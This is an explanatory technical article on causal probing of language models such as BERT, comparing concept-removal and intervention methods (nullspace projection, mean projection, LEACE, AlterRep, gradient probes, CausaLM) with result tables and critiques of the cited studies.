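In the main experiment, BERT received the complete sentence, and the researchers altered each word's representation just before the final prediction step. BERT then predicted the word. Without any removal, it was right 94.12 percent of the time (94.00 percent for the last three properties, which came from a different dataset).

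| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Random directions removed | Property removed | Labels added back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.00% | 12.31% | 7.05% | 73.78% |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.50% | 56.47% | 12.31% | 92.68% |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.34% | 89.65% | 61.92% | 97.26% |
| Names | 133 | 93.53% | 92.56% | 83.14% | 96.06% |
| Phrase start | 36 | 85.12% | 93.75% | 94.21% | 96.96% |
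| Phrase end | 22 | 83.09% | 93.86% | 94.32% | 96.93% |

Removing either version of part of speech did far more harm than removing random directions. Removing phrase boundaries did no harm, although a probe could predict them with over 83 percent accuracy. The rank correlation between probe accuracy and a property's importance was close to zero, and Elazar and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy does not predict importance.

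However, six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. The raw effects also have exactly the same ranking as the number of directions removed, from dependency labels (largest) to phrase ends (smallest). Relative to the random control, fine part of speech has the largest effect (44 points), followed by coarse part of speech (28), names (9) and dependency labels (5).

Identifying a visible word is also an odd test of a model trained to fill in hidden ones. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, BERT's accuracy was 56.98 percent before they removed any information. Removing fine part of speech lowered it to 6.01 percent, compared with 24.69 percent for the random control. Removing coarse part of speech lowered it to 33.28 percent, compared with 54.55 percent for the control.

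Removing coarse part of speech mostly harmed predictions of short grammatical words. Accuracy fell from 82 to 17 percent for determiners and from 78 to 4 percent for conjunctions, but only from 43 to 34 percent for nouns. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". One would expect such errors if BERT's representations no longer encoded what kind of word belongs in the gap. The random control left accuracy on determiners unchanged.

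### The dependency-label result

Removing dependency labels had the largest raw effect, but the evidence for it is the weakest. The procedure removed 738 of the 768 directions in the space and lowered accuracy from 94.12 to 7.05 percent. Removing 738 random directions produced 94 percent of that drop, lowering accuracy to 12.31 percent. Adding the correct labels back restored accuracy only to 73.78 percent, so the projections must have removed much more than the labels.

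When the words were hidden, the procedure removed 41 directions in each of 20 rounds, or 820 in total, which is more than the space has dimensions. Accuracy was 4.67 percent whether these directions or random ones were removed. We would expect this if nothing was left of the representation and BERT made the same guess every time.

The remaining gap of 5 points for visible words is compatible with BERT using dependency labels. But removing almost the whole representation leaves too little accuracy to tell how much the labels matter, or to conclude that they don't.

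### Mean projection and LEACE

Iterative nullspace projection needs many rounds partly because its classifiers depend on the words closest to the boundary between the groups and ignore where most words lie. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) proposed mean projection, which removes the direction from one group's average to the other's.

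In the example, the nouns average (2, 2) and the verbs (−2, 0), so the direction is (4, 2). Removing it moves one noun and one verb to (0, 0), and the other noun and verb to (−0.8, 1.6). This single projection makes the two groups identical, though the words still differ in other respects. Real data are less tidy, and a few outliers can pull an average away from most of its group. Still, one such projection removed the gender information that a linear classifier could read from word vectors, whereas iterative nullspace projection took 10 to 15 rounds. Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that the extra rounds had much the same effect as random projections.

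Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why averages are the right target. No linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if, and only if, the representations for every label have the same average. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the averages equal while moving the representations as little as possible:

r(**x**) = **x** − W⁺PW(**x** − **μ**)

Here **μ** is the average of all representations. W rescales the space so that the representations vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the part that correlates with the labels, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. The formula then subtracts the result from **x**. In the example, LEACE subtracts (2, 1) from each noun and adds it to each verb. This leaves a noun and a verb at (0, 0) and another noun and verb at (0, 2). The representations move an average squared distance of 5.0, compared with 5.4 for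 mean projection.

### The 2025 rerun

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with all three methods. They covered dependency labels and part of speech but could not obtain the data for names and phrase boundaries, so those results remain unchecked. The table shows their results for visible words. Similarity is the cosine between original and altered representations, where 1 means the direction has not changed.

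| Method and property | Directions removed | Similarity | Random directions removed | Property removed | Labels added back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nullspace projection** | | | | | |
| Dependency label | 779 | 0.31 | 4.67% | 8.74% | 87.06% |
| Fine part of speech | 765 | 0.37 | 4.86% | 14.60% | 92.23% |
| Coarse part of speech | 240 | 0.80 | 90.21% | 72.95% | 96.56% |
| **Mean projection** | | | | | |
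| Dependency label | 41 | 0.83 | 93.98% | 79.49% | 96.75% |
| Fine part of speech | 45 | 0.80 | 93.85% | 65.39% | 96.81% |
| Coarse part of speech | 12 | 0.91 | 94.05% | 86.87% | 96.80% |
| **LEACE** | | | | | |
| Dependency label | 41 | 0.92 | 93.71% | 86.82% | 96.58% |
| Fine part of speech | 45 | 0.95 | 94.01% | 70.96% | 96.83% |
| Coarse part of speech | 12 | 0.89 | 93.95% | 90.18% | 96.79% |

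Mean projection and LEACE passed both controls for all three properties. They changed the representations much less for dependency labels and fine part of speech, and linear probes could afterwards recover almost none of the removed property. Iterative nullspace projection passed the random-direction control only for coarse part of speech.

Its failure for fine part of speech contradicts the original result. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference to chance, since random factors affect how many rounds the procedure needs, and this time it removed 765 directions instead of 585. Their control also removed more than the procedure it was supposed to match. Removing 765 random directions leaves about 3 of the 768 dimensions, but the directions found by nullspace projection overlapped, so they removed only 617 independent dimensions. This mismatch makes the failure hard to interpret.

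The newer methods support the claim that BERT uses part of speech, and they also provide evidence that it uses dependency labels, which the original experiment did not. But the effects are much smaller. Removing fine part of speech causes a drop of 23 to 29 points instead of 82, removing dependency labels 7 to 15 instead of 87, and removing coarse part of speech 4 to 7 instead of 32. Nullspace projection also overestimated the effects of gender and race in the classifiers that Feder and colleagues studied.

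These numbers come from single runs on one model, and the two newer methods differ by up to 7 points, so the exact values are uncertain. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues again found large losses for determiners and conjunctions, but some of their categories seem to contain very few words, since accuracy on pronouns, for example, fell from exactly 100 percent to exactly 50 percent.

### What linear removal misses

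All three methods remove only the information that a linear classifier can use. After Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender from word vectors, a linear classifier distinguished male-associated from female-associated words with only 49.3 percent accuracy, but a small neural network still reached 85.0 percent. Haghighatkhah and colleagues measured a corresponding accuracy of 81.6 percent after mean projection.

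A language model can use the information that remains after removal. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes could again read most of it from later layers. For visible words, these probes were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. So if removing a property from one early layer has little effect, the model may have recovered that property in later layers.

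One remedy is to remove the property at every layer. Nullspace projection does too much damage for this to be practical, but LEACE does little enough. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove part of speech throughout LLaMA 7B, and the model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing random directions left the loss at 0.69.

In Pythia 12B, the loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20. A model that used only the frequency of each token, without context, would have a loss of 2.66. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should have a lower loss than that, so some of the increase probably comes from other damage.

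In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) tested removal methods on subject-verb agreement in BERT. They trained separate probes to measure completeness (how fully the intervention changed the subject's grammatical number) and selectivity (how well it preserved the number of another noun). On scales from 0 to 1, nullspace projection scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity, while the best method for reversing grammatical number scored 1.00 and 0.72.

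Canby and colleagues suggest that removal has a more basic problem, because a representation with number deleted corresponds to no possible sentence. "Boys" is a natural counterpart to "boy", but English has no version of the noun without number. The probes were also not trained on such representations, so the low completeness score may partly reflect probe errors.

Removal can still give useful results when the task cannot be solved without the property. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) used nullspace projection to remove number from BERT's representations, which made its agreement worse. BERT relied on separate sets of directions for noun number and verb number. Number information moved from the subject to the verb's position between layers 3 and 8, mostly through other words in the sentence. Pythia-70m also partly uses this route.

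### Information that models encode but may not use

A probe can read phrase boundaries from BERT's representations, but the model does not seem to need them, at least in the last layer. The models in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* also encoded properties that could not help with their task, and much of this information came from pretrained word embeddings.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, looked for the same gap on a task whose requirements are known exactly. They trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on balanced brackets, such as "([{}])". To predict a closing bracket, the model must find the most recent bracket that is still open. Probes could partly recover nesting depth and the distance between brackets from the representations.

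Removing the two directions most closely related to distance had no effect on accuracy for brackets that were far apart, while removing two random directions lowered it by 20 points. In harder versions of the task, blocking the model's attention to the correct opening bracket lowered accuracy by 97 points, compared with 1 point for blocking attention to a random position.

The model does seem to use the decoded directions elsewhere. Sharma and colleagues also removed them from the vectors that attention compares to select an earlier bracket, and the share of attention on the correct bracket fell by about 0.8 to 0.9, from nearly 1. The probes read the final layer's output, after attention has found the bracket, which may be why removing the information there did no harm.

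In a pilot experiment, the researchers trained the same kind of transformer on simple agreement sentences with up to three attractors. All four trained models were more than 99 percent accurate, and probes could read the subject's number almost perfectly. Blocking attention from the verb's position to the subject in the second layer reduced three of the models to chance accuracy. The fourth also used the first layer, and failed when the researchers blocked this attention in both layers.

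Sharma and colleagues present the pilot as further evidence that models do not need everything a probe can decode. But the model must use the subject's number, which determines the answer, and they report no test in which they removed it from the representations. The pilot shows that agreement depends on one attention link, but not that any decodable information goes unused.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, made a more direct comparison in Gemma 2 9B, which they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the direction of a truth probe into features. Of the 100 features that the probe weighted most, only 12 were also among the 100 that most affected the model's answer.

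Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13 percent of the answers, compared with 6 percent for features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1 percent for random features. Removing 54 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 27 percent. On statements that Tiwari and colleagues had not used to choose the features, the gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller, at 12.2 versus 8.5 percent. The features that mattered mainly to the probe therefore affected the model less, but their effect was not negligible.

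The reverse can also happen. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes models that count objects in images. Replacing certain middle-layer representations changed the count, even though probes could read little about it from them. Amnesic probing would miss such a case because it can delete only what a probe has found.

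## Relative clauses in BERT: reversing information in a representation

Removing a property from a representation can show that a model does worse without it, but not what the model used it for. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) introduced AlterRep, a method that changes the property's value instead. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as nullspace projection, but moves a representation to a chosen side of their decision boundaries. The researchers used it to test whether BERT uses information about where a relative clause ends when it predicts a verb.

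### The grammatical prediction

In "The skater the officers love [MASK] happy", "the officers love" is a relative clause that describes the skater. The masked verb belongs to the main clause, so it should be "is", to agree with "skater". A verb inside the relative clause would agree with "officers", as "love" does.

Suppose BERT's representation of the masked word encodes whether the word is inside or outside the relative clause, and BERT uses this to find the right noun. Changing the value to "inside" should then make "are" more probable, and reinforcing "outside" should make "is" more probable. If both nouns had the same number, neither change should affect these probabilities.

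### From removal to reversal

Nullspace projection produces a series of directions **w**₁, **w**₂ and so on, here taken to have length 1, all at right angles to one another. Each one separates words inside a relative clause from words outside it. Any representation **h** splits into two parts:

**h** = **n** + Σ (**h**·**w**ᵢ) **w**ᵢ

The first part, **n**, lies in the nullspace. The sum is the feature part, in which a positive **h**·**w**ᵢ stands for "inside" and a negative one for "outside". AlterRep keeps **n** and gives every term of the sum the same sign:

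**h**⁺ = **n** + α Σ |**h**·**w**ᵢ| **w**ᵢ  (inside)

**h**⁻ = **n** − α Σ |**h**·**w**ᵢ| **w**ᵢ  (outside)

The number α sets the strength of the intervention. For example, if **h** = (3, −1) and the feature lies on the second axis, then **w** = (0, 1). The nullspace part is (3, 0) and the feature part is (0, −1), which means "outside". With α = 4, the "inside" version is (3, 4) and the "outside" version is (3, −4). Removing the feature would give (3, 0).

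With α = 1, the "inside" version would be the exact mirror image, (3, 1), and the "outside" version would be the original vector. So α must be greater than 1 to reinforce a value that is already correct. The change is also smaller for words that start closer to the boundary. A word at (3, −0.1) moves only to (3, 0.4) or (3, −0.4).

### Training and test sentences

Ravfogel and colleagues trained separate classifiers for five types of relative clause.

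| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Object | The conspiracy that the employee welcomed divided the country |
| Object, without "that" | The conspiracy the employee welcomed divided the country |
| Passive | The conspiracy that was welcomed by the employee divided the country |
| Passive, shortened | The conspiracy welcomed by the employee divided the country |
| Subject | The employee that welcomed the conspiracy searched the buildings |

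They generated 4,800 sentences of each type, plus matching sentences without a relative clause. For example, "book" is inside a relative clause in "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" but not in "My cousin liked the book and hated movies", so a classifier cannot succeed just by learning which words tend to appear in relative clauses.

For each type, the researchers kept eight directions out of BERT's 768 and set α to 4. They then tested BERT on 1,750 sentences per construction, mostly adapted from Marvin and Linzen's templates, with "is" or "are" as the missing verb. They changed the masked word's representation in one layer at a time, let the remaining layers run, and measured

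error probability = p(wrong verb) / [p(wrong verb) + p(right verb)]

### Which sentences and layers responded

Before the intervention, BERT gave the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one in 95 percent of sentences with an attractor inside the relative clause, and its average error probability was 8 percent. The table shows the largest changes in BERT-base, the 12-layer version.

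| Intervention and sentences | Change in error probability |
|---|---|
| "Inside", with an attractor | +14 points (layer 7) |
| "Outside", with an attractor | −2 points (layer 6) |
| "Outside", only sentences BERT first got wrong | −16 points (layer 6) |
| Either, without an attractor or without a relative clause | no significant change |
| Either, along random directions | very small, with no predicted pattern |

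The predicted effects appeared only in layers 5 to 8. Even the largest increase left the average error probability at about 22 percent, so BERT still usually favoured the right verb. The 2-point decrease was within the margin of error, which is unsurprising because BERT had so few errors to correct. The intervention made BERT prefer the right verb in up to 30 percent of the sentences it had first got wrong. Some of that gain may not be specific to relative clauses, since an arbitrary disturbance can also correct BERT on sentences selected because it got them wrong.

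The sentences without a relative clause included "The bankers knew the officer [MASK] nice", where the masked verb is inside a different kind of embedded clause. The intervention had no significant effect there either, which suggests that the directions do not represent embedded clauses in general.

Directions learned from one type of relative clause changed the verb in sentences with another type, but less strongly. BERT's representation of relative clauses therefore seems to be partly shared across types and partly specific to each. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) extends the search for shared structure to seven constructions, including relative clauses and several kinds of question.

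Averaging over the five types hides a weakness in the prediction. It has a grammatical basis for object clauses, but not for subject clauses such as "The officers that love the skater". The verb inside that clause ("love") agrees with "officers", the noun outside it, so marking the masked word as "inside" gives no grammatical reason to choose "is". The same is true of passive clauses, where "was" agrees with "conspiracy" rather than "employee". Any increase in errors for these types would suggest that BERT follows a simpler rule, favouring a noun on the same side of the clause boundary as the verb.

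Most other sizes of BERT gave similar results. In BERT-large, layers 12 to 17 of 24 responded. In three smaller models, one or two middle layers responded more to the "inside" intervention than to random directions, although random directions had a larger effect than in BERT-base. The smallest model, with two layers, showed no effect beyond that of random directions.

### Why only the middle layers

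Probes distinguished words inside a relative clause from words outside it with over 90 percent accuracy in every layer above the word embeddings. Ravfogel and colleagues take the contrast between this accuracy and the intervention results as further evidence that a model does not necessarily use information that a probe can detect.

The timing of agreement offers a more specific explanation. Lasri and colleagues found that removing number information from the subject noun harmed BERT's agreement only up to layer 8, while removing it from the masked verb did so only after layer 9. By the last layers, the verb's position already has the number, so information about which noun the verb agrees with no longer matters. In the first layers, the intervention may come too early, because later layers can recover the clause boundary, as they did with part of speech.

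### What a predicted direction adds

Removing information should only lower accuracy, whereas reversing it should raise errors with one sign of the intervention and lower them with the other, and only when the two nouns differ in number. General damage to the representation is unlikely to produce the latter pattern.

Reversal can also push a model's accuracy below chance. When a model chooses between two verb forms, losing all information about number should leave it at about 50 percent accuracy. Accuracy far below that means the model is using the wrong number. Accuracy did not fall that far in the relative-clause experiment, but it did in Hao and Linzen's *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (2023). They used the AlterRep sentences but reversed the subject's grammatical number instead of the clause boundary. At their strongest setting, which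 moves a vector as far as α = 4 does in AlterRep, changing every word's representation in layer 8 lowered BERT's accuracy from 91.7 to 15.4 percent.

Changing only the subject in that layer lowered accuracy to 57.5 percent. The effect was weaker partly because of sentences like "The author that admires the teacher is happy", where "admires" also shows that the subject is singular. In sentences without such a clue, changing only the subject brought accuracy close to zero in layers 0 to 6.

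Hao and Linzen contrast their results with AlterRep's effects, which they put at no more than 35 points, and conclude that those smaller effects show only an influence on BERT's choice. The comparison is uneven because Hao and Linzen reversed the information that directly determines the verb, usually at every word, whereas AlterRep changed one clue about which noun to use, at one word. One would expect a smaller effect from AlterRep even if BERT relied heavily on that clue.

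### Whether the directions also encode number

The relative-clause result would mean much less if the eight directions also encoded grammatical number, because changing them could then directly change which verb form BERT predicts. Ravfogel and colleagues tried to prevent this by putting all the training verbs in the past tense, which in English usually has the same form in the singular and plural. The "was" in full passive clauses is an exception, and the nouns are still singular or plural.

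The control sentences provide better evidence. A direction that promoted plural verbs should also affect sentences without an attractor, but the eight directions did not. The results across layers also support this interpretation, because number at the masked verb matters most in the last layers, where AlterRep did not have the predicted effect. Both arguments apply to the eight-dimensional version. With 32 or 64 directions, intervening on the word embeddings did affect the control sentences, so a larger subspace may include unrelated information that BERT uses for agreement.

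### Strong interventions and unnatural representations

In the example, (3, 4) is four times as far from the boundary as the original vector. BERT may never produce such a vector by itself. Ravfogel and colleagues found similar patterns for several values of α, but errors in the control sentences also rose when α was 8 and, to a lesser extent, when it was 6. They suggest that the altered representations had moved too far from natural ones.

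A small α does not remove the problem. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric reason in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose natural representations fill a circle of radius 1. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are natural, but combining the first coordinate of the first point with the second coordinate of the second gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. AlterRep similarly combines an unchanged part of a representation with a changed one. It also gives all eight feature coordinates the same sign, whereas natural words probably often have mixed signs, since the later classifiers are less accurate.

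An unnatural vector is harmless if its unusual features don't affect the rest of the network. Grant and colleagues warn that it may activate a pathway the model never normally uses and still produce the predicted answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested for this by planting such pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so the researchers could switch them off and see which successful interventions had depended on them. A representation's distance from the nearest natural representation gave little or no help in identifying those interventions, and on a pronoun task it was worse than guessing.

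In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions depended on neurons operating outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30 percent for one agreement test, in which the researchers kept the search from using the most obvious directions. Their method often misses pathways whose neurons each stay within their normal range, so the low figures do not prove safety. They did not test AlterRep or BERT.

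### Following a probe's gradient

Like nullspace projection, AlterRep can change only information that a linear classifier can use, so its null results in the early and late layers are weaker evidence than its positive results.

In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) used a more flexible method. They trained probes to predict a sentence's structure from BERT's representations, then chose a different structure as the target. The gradient of the probe's error shows how to adjust each number in the representation to bring the probe's prediction closer to that target. They made many small adjustments this way, then put the altered representation back into BERT.

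They chose sentences with two valid readings. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog [MASK] falling", the verb is "were" if she saw both of them falling, and "was" if "the dog was falling" is a separate statement. With a probe for the distance between words in the sentence's structure, moving the representations towards the first reading made plural verbs more probable, as predicted. A probe for each word's depth in the structure had no consistent effect. Neither type of probe worked consistently in a version of BERT trained to answer questions.

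Some of these null results were caused by the probes. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) showed that BERT encodes syntax redundantly. The paper estimated that the two halves of a representation contained 2.2 and 2.6 units of information about word depth, but the whole contained only 2.7, so most of the information was duplicated. If a probe uses one copy and the model uses the other, changing the probe's copy will not change the model's answer. The researchers therefore hid random parts of the representation while training the probes, which forced them to use every copy. Interventions with depth probes then changed BERT's predictions, and the question-answering model also showed signs of using syntax. AlterRep is partly protected from this problem because each new classifier has to find information that the previous ones left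 behind.

### Recent reliability tests

AlterRep scored best when Canby and colleagues tested interventions on grammatical number in BERT. Their reliability score is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, which is low if either is low. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, applied the same measures to two models that predict text from left to right. Both studies used Linzen and colleagues' Wikipedia sentences, and the scores below are for the final layer.

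| Model | Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| BERT | Gradient, one step | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| BERT | Gradient, many steps | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Gradient, one step | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Gradient, many steps | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
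| Pythia-70M | AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Pythia-70M | Gradient, one step | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Pythia-70M | Gradient, many steps | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

AlterRep almost always changed the grammatical number that a separate probe decoded from the representation, but in Pythia-70M it also greatly disrupted the information a probe could decode about another noun. In BERT, it had an advantage only in layers 10 to 12. The gradient methods were more reliable in layers 1 to 9, which include all the layers where the relative-clause intervention had worked. These tests concern number, so they do not show how selectively AlterRep changes information about clause boundaries.

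Khorasani and colleagues propose a method that needs no probe to change the representation. It follows the gradient of the difference between the two verbs' scores, raising one and lowering the other. Its reliability was 0.87 in Llama and 0.89 in Pythia-70M, higher than any score in the table. But a method that searches for a change in the verb cannot test whether the model uses clause boundaries, or even number, to choose the verb. AlterRep can test whether the model uses clause boundaries, because its classifiers learn only whether a word is inside a relative clause, and the effect on the verb is measured afterwards.

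## Adjectives, gender and race in text classifiers: retraining the encoder to forget a concept

Nullspace projection and AlterRep edit a representation after BERT has computed it. Feder and colleagues proposed CausaLM, which instead retrains BERT to stop computing information about a chosen concept. Their models label whole texts, for example as positive or negative reviews, rather than predicting a missing word, and they estimate how much a concept such as adjectives or gender affects the label. For three of their four concepts, they could also change the concept directly in the text and compare their estimates with the measured effects.

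### The politician and the adjectives

The example of the politician and the adjectives comes from a news commentary that calls Donald Trump "petty" and "vindictive". If harsh adjectives are more common in articles about him, a classifier that reacts only to adjectives will label those articles more negatively. A classifier that reacts only to his name will also label articles with harsh adjectives more negatively, because more of them are about him. Comparing groups of articles therefore cannot show which classifier is politically biased.

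To decide what to hold fixed, a researcher has to assume something about how the texts came about. Feder and colleagues draw these assumptions as a causal graph, with arrows from causes to effects, and also write them as two equations:

(C₀, C₁, …, Cₖ) = h(ε_C)

X = g(C₀, C₁, …, Cₖ, ε_X)

Each C is 1 if a concept is present in the text and 0 if not. The function h produces all the concepts together from random influences ε_C, so they can be correlated. The function g turns them into the text X, and ε_X covers everything else that shapes the wording. An encoder φ, here BERT, converts the text into a representation φ(X), from which a classifier f computes a probability for each label. The treated concept is the one whose effect the researcher wants to know. A control concept is one that is correlated with the treated concept but should stay intact.

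The graph assumes that one concept can change while the others stay the same. The paper gives a medical example in which this fails. A doctor recommends a treatment because a patient is depressed, then writes a note that reflects the recommendation. Changing the depression would also change the recommendation, so the estimate would include the effect that passes through the recommendation. If depression alone determines the recommendation, no method can separate that effect from the rest, because nobody can know what the doctor would have recommended otherwise.

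Text generators could not yet remove most concepts from an article, so Feder and colleagues looked for a new encoder φ′ that gives two texts the same representation if they differ only in the treated concept. An encoder that gave every text the same vector would meet this condition, so φ′ must also represent the other concepts as the original encoder φ does.

### Training BERT to forget

BERT originally learned by filling in hidden words and judging whether one passage follows another. Feder and colleagues continued this training on the texts of their task and attached two small classifiers to BERT, one for the treated concept and one for the control concept. The quantity that training minimises is

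L = L_words + L_passages + L_control − λ L_treated

Each L on the right is the error on one task, and λ, which was 1 in these experiments, sets the strength of the forgetting. Because of the minus sign, BERT lowers the total loss by increasing the treated-concept classifier's error. The classifier must still be trained to reduce its own error, because otherwise BERT could achieve a low loss against a poor classifier without removing the concept.

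Gradient reversal trains the treated-concept classifier to reduce its error while training BERT to increase that error. The gradient of an error measures how the error would change if a weight increased slightly, and ordinary training moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Gradient reversal adds a layer between BERT and the classifier that passes the representation on unchanged, but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back to BERT.

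For illustration, suppose one of BERT's weights is 0.50, the gradient of the classifier's error with respect to that weight is 0.3, and each training step moves a weight by 0.1 times its gradient. Ordinary training would lower the weight to 0.47. Reversing the gradient raises it to 0.53 instead, which makes the concept harder to predict. The classifier's own weights still move in the direction that reduces its error.

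| Treated concept | What BERT learns to forget | What BERT learns to keep | Label to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | whether a hidden word is an adjective | the part of speech of all other words | sentiment |
| Topic | whether a topic is unusually prominent | the prominence of a related topic | sentiment |
| Gender | the gender of the person in the sentence | the person's race | mood |
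| Race | the race of the person in the sentence | the person's gender | mood |

The estimate then takes four steps:

1. Train a classifier for sentiment or mood on the original BERT.
2. Retrain a copy of BERT to forget the treated concept.
3. Train a new classifier for the same task on the retrained copy.
4. Run both on the test texts and compare the probabilities of the labels.

Feder and colleagues call the resulting quantity the textual representation-based average treatment effect, or TReATE:

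TReATE = ‖ E[f(φ(X))] − E[f(φ′(X))] ‖

The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences over all labels. If the original model gives three labels probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the retrained one gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the effect is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6. The formula uses the same symbol, f, for both classifiers that the procedure trains.

### Nine comparisons with a measured effect

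For adjectives, the researchers took film and product reviews and deleted every word that an automatic tagger had marked as an adjective, so "It's a lovely table" became "It's a table". For gender and race, they generated 33,738 sentences from 42 templates and labelled them with moods such as joy and anger. For example, "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym" has a gender counterfactual with "Dan" and "he", and a race counterfactual with "Nia", a name from their list of African-American names. The ground truth is the average change in the output of the classifier on the original BERT when it is given the counterfactual instead of the original text.

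As a baseline, they also computed CONEXP (short for conditional expectation), the observed difference between the average predictions for texts with and without the concept.

Each dataset came in three versions. In the balanced version of the reviews, the correlation between the share of adjectives and the sentiment label was only 0.06. For the gentle version, the researchers deleted the half of the negative reviews with the most adjectives, which raised the correlation to 0.40. For the aggressive version, they also deleted the half of the positive reviews with the fewest adjectives, which raised it to 0.76. The correlations for gender and race reached about 0.24. A classifier trained on aggressive data can predict the label better by using the concept, and a good estimator should detect that use.

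| Concept | Version | Ground truth | CausaLM | CONEXP | Nullspace projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | balanced | 0.397 | 0.385 | 0.010 | – |
| Adjectives | gentle | 0.376 | 0.351 | 0.094 | – |
| Adjectives | aggressive | 0.634 | 0.603 | 0.126 | – |
| Gender | balanced | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.020 | 0.313 |
| Gender | gentle | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.076 | 0.331 |
| Gender | aggressive | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.057 | 0.437 |
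| Race | balanced | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.080 | 0.591 |
| Race | gentle | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.044 | 0.621 |
| Race | aggressive | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.190 | 0.650 |

The formula sums over the two labels, so an effect of 0.397 means the probability of "positive" changes by about 0.20 in a typical review. (One sentence in the paper describes an average over labels instead, which would make the change 0.40.) CausaLM's estimate is within 0.04 of the ground truth in all nine comparisons. It also reflects the large increase in the effect of race between the gentle and aggressive versions.

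These effects would not have shown up in the classifier's accuracy. Feder and colleagues also calculated the difference in accuracy between texts with and without the concept, a common measure of bias. For gender, that difference was 0.003 in both the balanced and the aggressive version, while the measured effect rose from 0.086 to 0.210.

Nullspace projection overestimated every effect, and the paper suggests this is because it does not protect control concepts. The setup probably contributed. The estimate compares the predictions of a logistic regression that uses a single summary vector from BERT with those of the original model, which also uses the vectors for individual tokens. The two classifiers would disagree on many sentences even with no concept removed. This would explain why the estimates for race stay between 0.59 and 0.65 while the true effect grows from 0.014 to 0.345.

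### Checking what BERT forgot and kept

Researchers have no ground truth outside an experiment like this one, so Feder and colleagues proposed checks that do not need it. They trained new classifiers to predict the treated concept from each encoder. Some classifiers were almost 100 percent accurate with the original BERT. With the retrained BERT, accuracy was only slightly above chance for gender and adjectives, and somewhat higher for race and topics.

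Accuracy on the control concepts fell by 2 to 10 percentage points, so BERT mostly retained them. Its ability to fill in hidden words also barely declined. The accuracy figures come from probes, and a classifier can miss information that another part of the model could use. They also cover only the controls the researchers thought of, and the paper acknowledges that the reviews may contain other confounders of adjectives.

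There was no ground truth for the effects of topics, because nobody can remove a review's topic without changing the rest of the review, so the researchers tested whether the estimates varied sensibly between five kinds of review. In the aggressive version, the effect of a topic typical of films was 0.605 for film reviews, 0.492 for DVDs and about 0.27 for electronics and kitchen appliances. Protecting an additional related topic changed the estimate for film reviews by less than 0.02 in every version. This is reassuring if the important confounders were among the topics they tried.

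### Opposite changes that do not cancel

TReATE is defined by averaging the predictions first and then measuring the difference, but in their experiments Feder and colleagues measured the difference for each text first and then averaged, which can give a different result. Suppose retraining raises the probability of "positive" by 0.2 for one review and lowers it by 0.2 for another. The average prediction stays the same, so the effect is 0 under the definition. But the probability of "negative" moves by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the method used in the experiments gives 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 for each review, and an average of 0.4.

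Averaging last makes sense for adjectives because deleting "lovely" should lower a prediction and deleting "awful" should raise it, and averaging first would let these changes cancel. The ground truth also averages last, so comparing it with CausaLM is fair in this respect. But CONEXP averages first, so its value of 0.010 for the balanced reviews may be a good estimate of the net shift towards "positive", and its large distance from 0.397 does not show that confounding biased it.

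The CONEXP value for race in the balanced version is also doubtful. The paper gives 0.08 with an impossible confidence interval, from 0.02 to 0.014. If the intended values were 0.008 and an interval from 0.002 to 0.014, CONEXP was closer to the truth than CausaLM in this case.

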